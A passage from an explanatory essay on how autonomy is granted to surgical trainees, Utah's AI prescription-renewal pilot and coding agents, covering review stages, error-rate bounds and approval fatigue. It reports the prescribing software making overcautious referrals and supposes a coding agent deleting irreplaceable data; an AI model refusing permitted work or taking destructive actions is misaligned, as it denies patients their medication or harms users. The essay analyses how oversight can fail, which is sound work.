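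Supervisors are supposed to consider technical skill and also whether the trainee admits mistakes and calls for help at the right time, because a learner who is confidently wrong won't ask for help. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car had this fault and stopped requesting demonstrations while it was still bumping into traffic.

Brian George and colleagues studied how these judgements change in *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice* (2017), using ratings of 10,130 procedures from 14 training programmes. For the core operations, supervisors rated 12% of first-year performances and 77% of final-year performances as ready for independent practice or better. Final-year trainees had real autonomy in about 66% of procedures. Supervisors were still guiding the rest, so those ratings partly describe the trainee and supervisor together, just as a safety driver's record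 partly describes the ​car and driver together.

A supervisor can consider evidence that a count of outcomes leaves out, such as whether the trainee hesitated before the right cut or got away with a careless one. But supervisors may be too lenient or too reluctant to hand over the instruments, and a trainee can't easily tell which problem is affecting the decision. A chart of the trainee's successes and failures helps with this.

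### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart keeps a running score for each trainee. The score rises with every failure and falls with every success, and the trainee passes when it has fallen to a set limit. The chart uses the same mathematics as Wald's sequential test, which lets testers accept or reject a car at any point in its test drive.

Someone first has to choose an acceptable failure rate, a, and an unacceptable one, b. The credit for each success is then

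s = ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) / [ln(b/a) + ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))]

and the penalty for each failure is 1 − s. Suppose a hospital accepts failure in 10% of cases but not in 20%, and tolerates a 10% chance of a wrong verdict either way. Each success then lowers the score by 0.145, each failure raises it by 0.855, and the limits are 2.71 above and below the starting point.

| Trainee's record | Verdict |
|---|---|
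| No failures | Passes after 19 cases |
| One failure | Passes after 26 cases |
| Three failures, spread out | Passes after 40 cases |
| Four failures in the first four cases | Reaches the upper limit and needs more training |

On the chart, one failure cancels about six successes. A trainee whose true failure rate is 5% would typically need about 30 cases to pass, but unlike a fixed quota, the number depends on the trainee's performance. The chart can also count a takeover by the supervisor as a failure, so the trainee doesn't get credit for the supervisor's skill.

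The method is quick only because failures are common. Human drivers in IIHS's study had roughly four police-reportable crashes per million miles. If a chart with the same tolerance for wrong verdicts were used to decide whether a car has two such crashes per million miles or four, the car would need 1.1 million miles without a crash to pass, and each crash would add about 350,000 more.

Ward and colleagues applied a version of the chart to British trainees in *An analysis of the learning curve to achieve competency at colonoscopy using the JETS database* (2014). Both surgeons and other doctors learn colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The team studied 36,730 examinations by 297 trainees and defined competence as reaching the far end of the bowel at least 90% of the time. The group's average reached 90% after 233 examinations. But by the chart, only 41% of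 trainees were competent after 200, the British minimum for certification.

Some of the other 59% may already have been good enough, since a trainee can become competent before recording enough successes to show it on the chart. The chart also reflects only the outcomes it counts, and counting is little help with rare injuries. A colonoscopy perforates the bowel in perhaps one case in 1,000, and a trainee with that risk would have an 82% chance of finishing 200 examinations without a perforation. For this injury, which matters most, trainers still depend on watching how the trainee handles the instrument.

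### Prescribing: Utah's first 250 patients

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

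Doctronic argued for the pilot by saying that most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors, that renewals take up much of their time, and that patients who run out of medication may stop treatment. It also called renewal low-risk, because clinicians often renew long-term drugs without speaking to the patient.

Utah and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025 that ends full supervision in three phases. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires a physician to check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision after the prescription goes out. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

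Press accounts give a stricter rule than the agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Deseret News (2026) reported in late April that the software had not yet reached 250 in all nine classes. The agreement's drug list also has nine classes, but its threshold is 250 patients in total. Officials may have tightened the rule later, since the agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing. In April, they defended the phases in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which says that the software must show "consistent safety" before moving on but gives no number.

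Reviewing 250 patients in total is a much weaker test than reviewing 250 in each of the nine classes. By the zero-failure bound, 250 decisions without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.2%. If those 250 patients were spread evenly over the nine classes, each class would have about 28, enough to exclude only an error rate above roughly 10%. Reviewing 250 in every class without an error would lower the limit to 1.2% for each. Neither version would provide much evidence about a single drug, because an even spread over 190 drugs gives fewer than two patients per drug in the first version and about 12 prescriptions per drug in the second.

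In a large service, even a 1.2% error rate would mean 1,200 errors per 100,000 renewals. The agreement doesn't base the figure of 250 on any target error rate. Two of Utah's later pilots, Legion's and Nolla's, have the same staged design. Legion's keeps Doctronic's case counts but adds pass marks, while Nolla's has smaller counts.

| Pilot | Checked before issue | Checked afterwards | Required agreement with physicians | Error rate a clean first stage excludes |
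|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | None stated | Above 1.2% |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% | Above 1.2% |
| Nolla, acne creams and gels | 100 patients | 400 patients | None reported | Above 3% |

The Legion figures come from a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, and the Nolla figures come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla's software chooses a new treatment, which is harder than renewing an old one, but a wrong acne cream usually does little harm, so a shorter trial is defensible.

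### What the physicians found

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

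Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians approved. The second review could only raise the first figure, because nobody seems to have sought a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agree with the software as often as with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible benchmark, provided both rates cover the same mix of cases.

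Legion's software would fail its first stage with a score of either 91% or 97%. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement among its measures but sets no pass mark, so officials must decide what is good enough after seeing the result. Waymo's Safety Board doesn't publish its targets, but it does approve them beforehand.

Agreement is also a limited measure of safety, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the software and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to the patient's health records a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list better use of records among the improvements. Harm from a bad renewal may also appear months later, when a different doctor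 is treating the patient. This makes prescribing errors harder to notice than a crash, although stopping a drug is much easier than reversing the damage from a crash.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state described the disagreements as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. Doctronic's own physicians produced the early figures, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

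Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. They had learned of it only after it began, and they argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also rejects the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task. The state refused because a physician was still approving every prescription. That reason was sound for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the phases in which no physician reviews prescriptions beforehand. The American College of Physicians wants independently validated evidence before any step toward removing that review.

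Seven months in, Utah's AI prescribing pilot programme was still in its first phase. The state has set up a working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list. In Tribune Chronicle's *Is AI the right prescription?* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania says that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and should hold it to standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

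The evidence could become weaker after release if Doctronic changes the software. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals were overcautious. This would move the software's cut-off to a point that was not tested on the first 250 patients, just as miles driven before a driving-software update are evidence only about the earlier version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, warns of this kind of "scope creep" in a commentary quoted by TechTarget.

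The other is the monthly sample. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous (both figures are invented). Physicians who review 10% of them would find a dangerous one about every ten months. They would quickly notice a general decline in quality, but the state would depend on pharmacists, complaints and injured patients to learn of rare errors.

### Office software: freedom by habit

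People who use coding agents, programs that write and run software on request, make small decisions throughout the day about whether to let the agent act unsupervised. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval instead.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that new users automatically approve all of an AI agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, according to Blockchain.News. They seem to stop checking each step in advance and instead watch for problems as the agent works.

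In flying and surgery, the experience that counts towards release is the learner's. The 750 sessions are the supervisor's. A user's 750th session doesn't make the agent more practised than it was in the first, and by then the user may be running a different model altogether. Growing trust is therefore not a measurement of the agent, and several other things could produce it:

- Users learn to give clearer instructions and choose suitable tasks, so the pair gets better results even if the agent is unchanged.
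- Some users always wanted more automation and only later found the setting, a possibility that Anthropic raises itself.
- People who had a bad experience may have left, so those who remain after 750 sessions are the satisfied ones.
- Users get tired of clicking.

The last of these also weakens the record from supervised sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approvals from someone who has stopped reading them are little evidence that a system is ready to work unsupervised, as were Uber's supervised miles with a driver watching television.

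Even an attentive user can't learn much about rare disasters. If an agent deletes something irreplaceable once in 10,000 sessions, a user has a 93% chance of getting through 750 sessions without seeing it happen, and 750 clean sessions rule out only rates above one in 250. The company can learn much more. A later report by Anthropic analyses about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people. At that rate, a sample of that size would contain about 40 such deletions, though someone would have to be able to recognise them in the data.

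Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. It cites, among other evidence, an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but METR's measure requires success only half the time. It shows what an agent can do, but not how often or how badly it fails, which users need to know before leaving it to work alone. Someone could measure this by checking a random sample of automatically approved work, as Utah plans to do with renewals, and recording how much of it people later had to repair.

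Habit is still a reasonable guide for much of this work. A programmer who keeps old versions can restore a broken file in a minute, so finding the agent's limits by trial and error does little harm. Relying on habit is dangerous when the agent can send emails, move money or delete the backups.

### Which criterion suits which skill

| Criterion | Where it decides | What it shows | What it can miss |
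|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | American airline pilots | Exposure to ordinary work | Whether the learner can handle an emergency |
| Counted successes | Cumulative sum charts, Utah's pilots | The rate of common, visible errors | Rare harm, and harm that appears later |
| A supervisor's judgement | Surgical entrustment | How the learner works and when they ask for help | Weaknesses that the supervisor's help conceals |
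| Habit | Coding agents | How comfortable the user is | How reliable the agent is |

Hours of experience are the easiest of these measures to check but the least informative, especially when the learner collects them in easy conditions. Counting outcomes works much better in surgery than in driving, except for the worst outcomes. Perforated bowels, dangerous prescription renewals and deleted archives are, like fatal crashes, too rare for an assessor to estimate their rate from one learner's record.

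Being able to undo a mistake justifies letting a learner work unsupervised sooner only if somebody notices the mistake in time. By that standard, it is reasonable to let an agent risk a coding error that breaks a test, but not a prescription renewal that slowly damages a patient's kidneys, even though a doctor could have stopped the drug on any day.

The surgeons' practice of granting independence task by task transfers well to the other fields. Self-driving car companies already do something similar when they release a car on city streets before freeways. A user can let a coding agent edit files freely in a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes can't spread, and still require approval before it touches anything outside. Anthropic says sandboxes take effort to maintain because each new ability needs its own configuration. This may be why users choose to approve everything instead.
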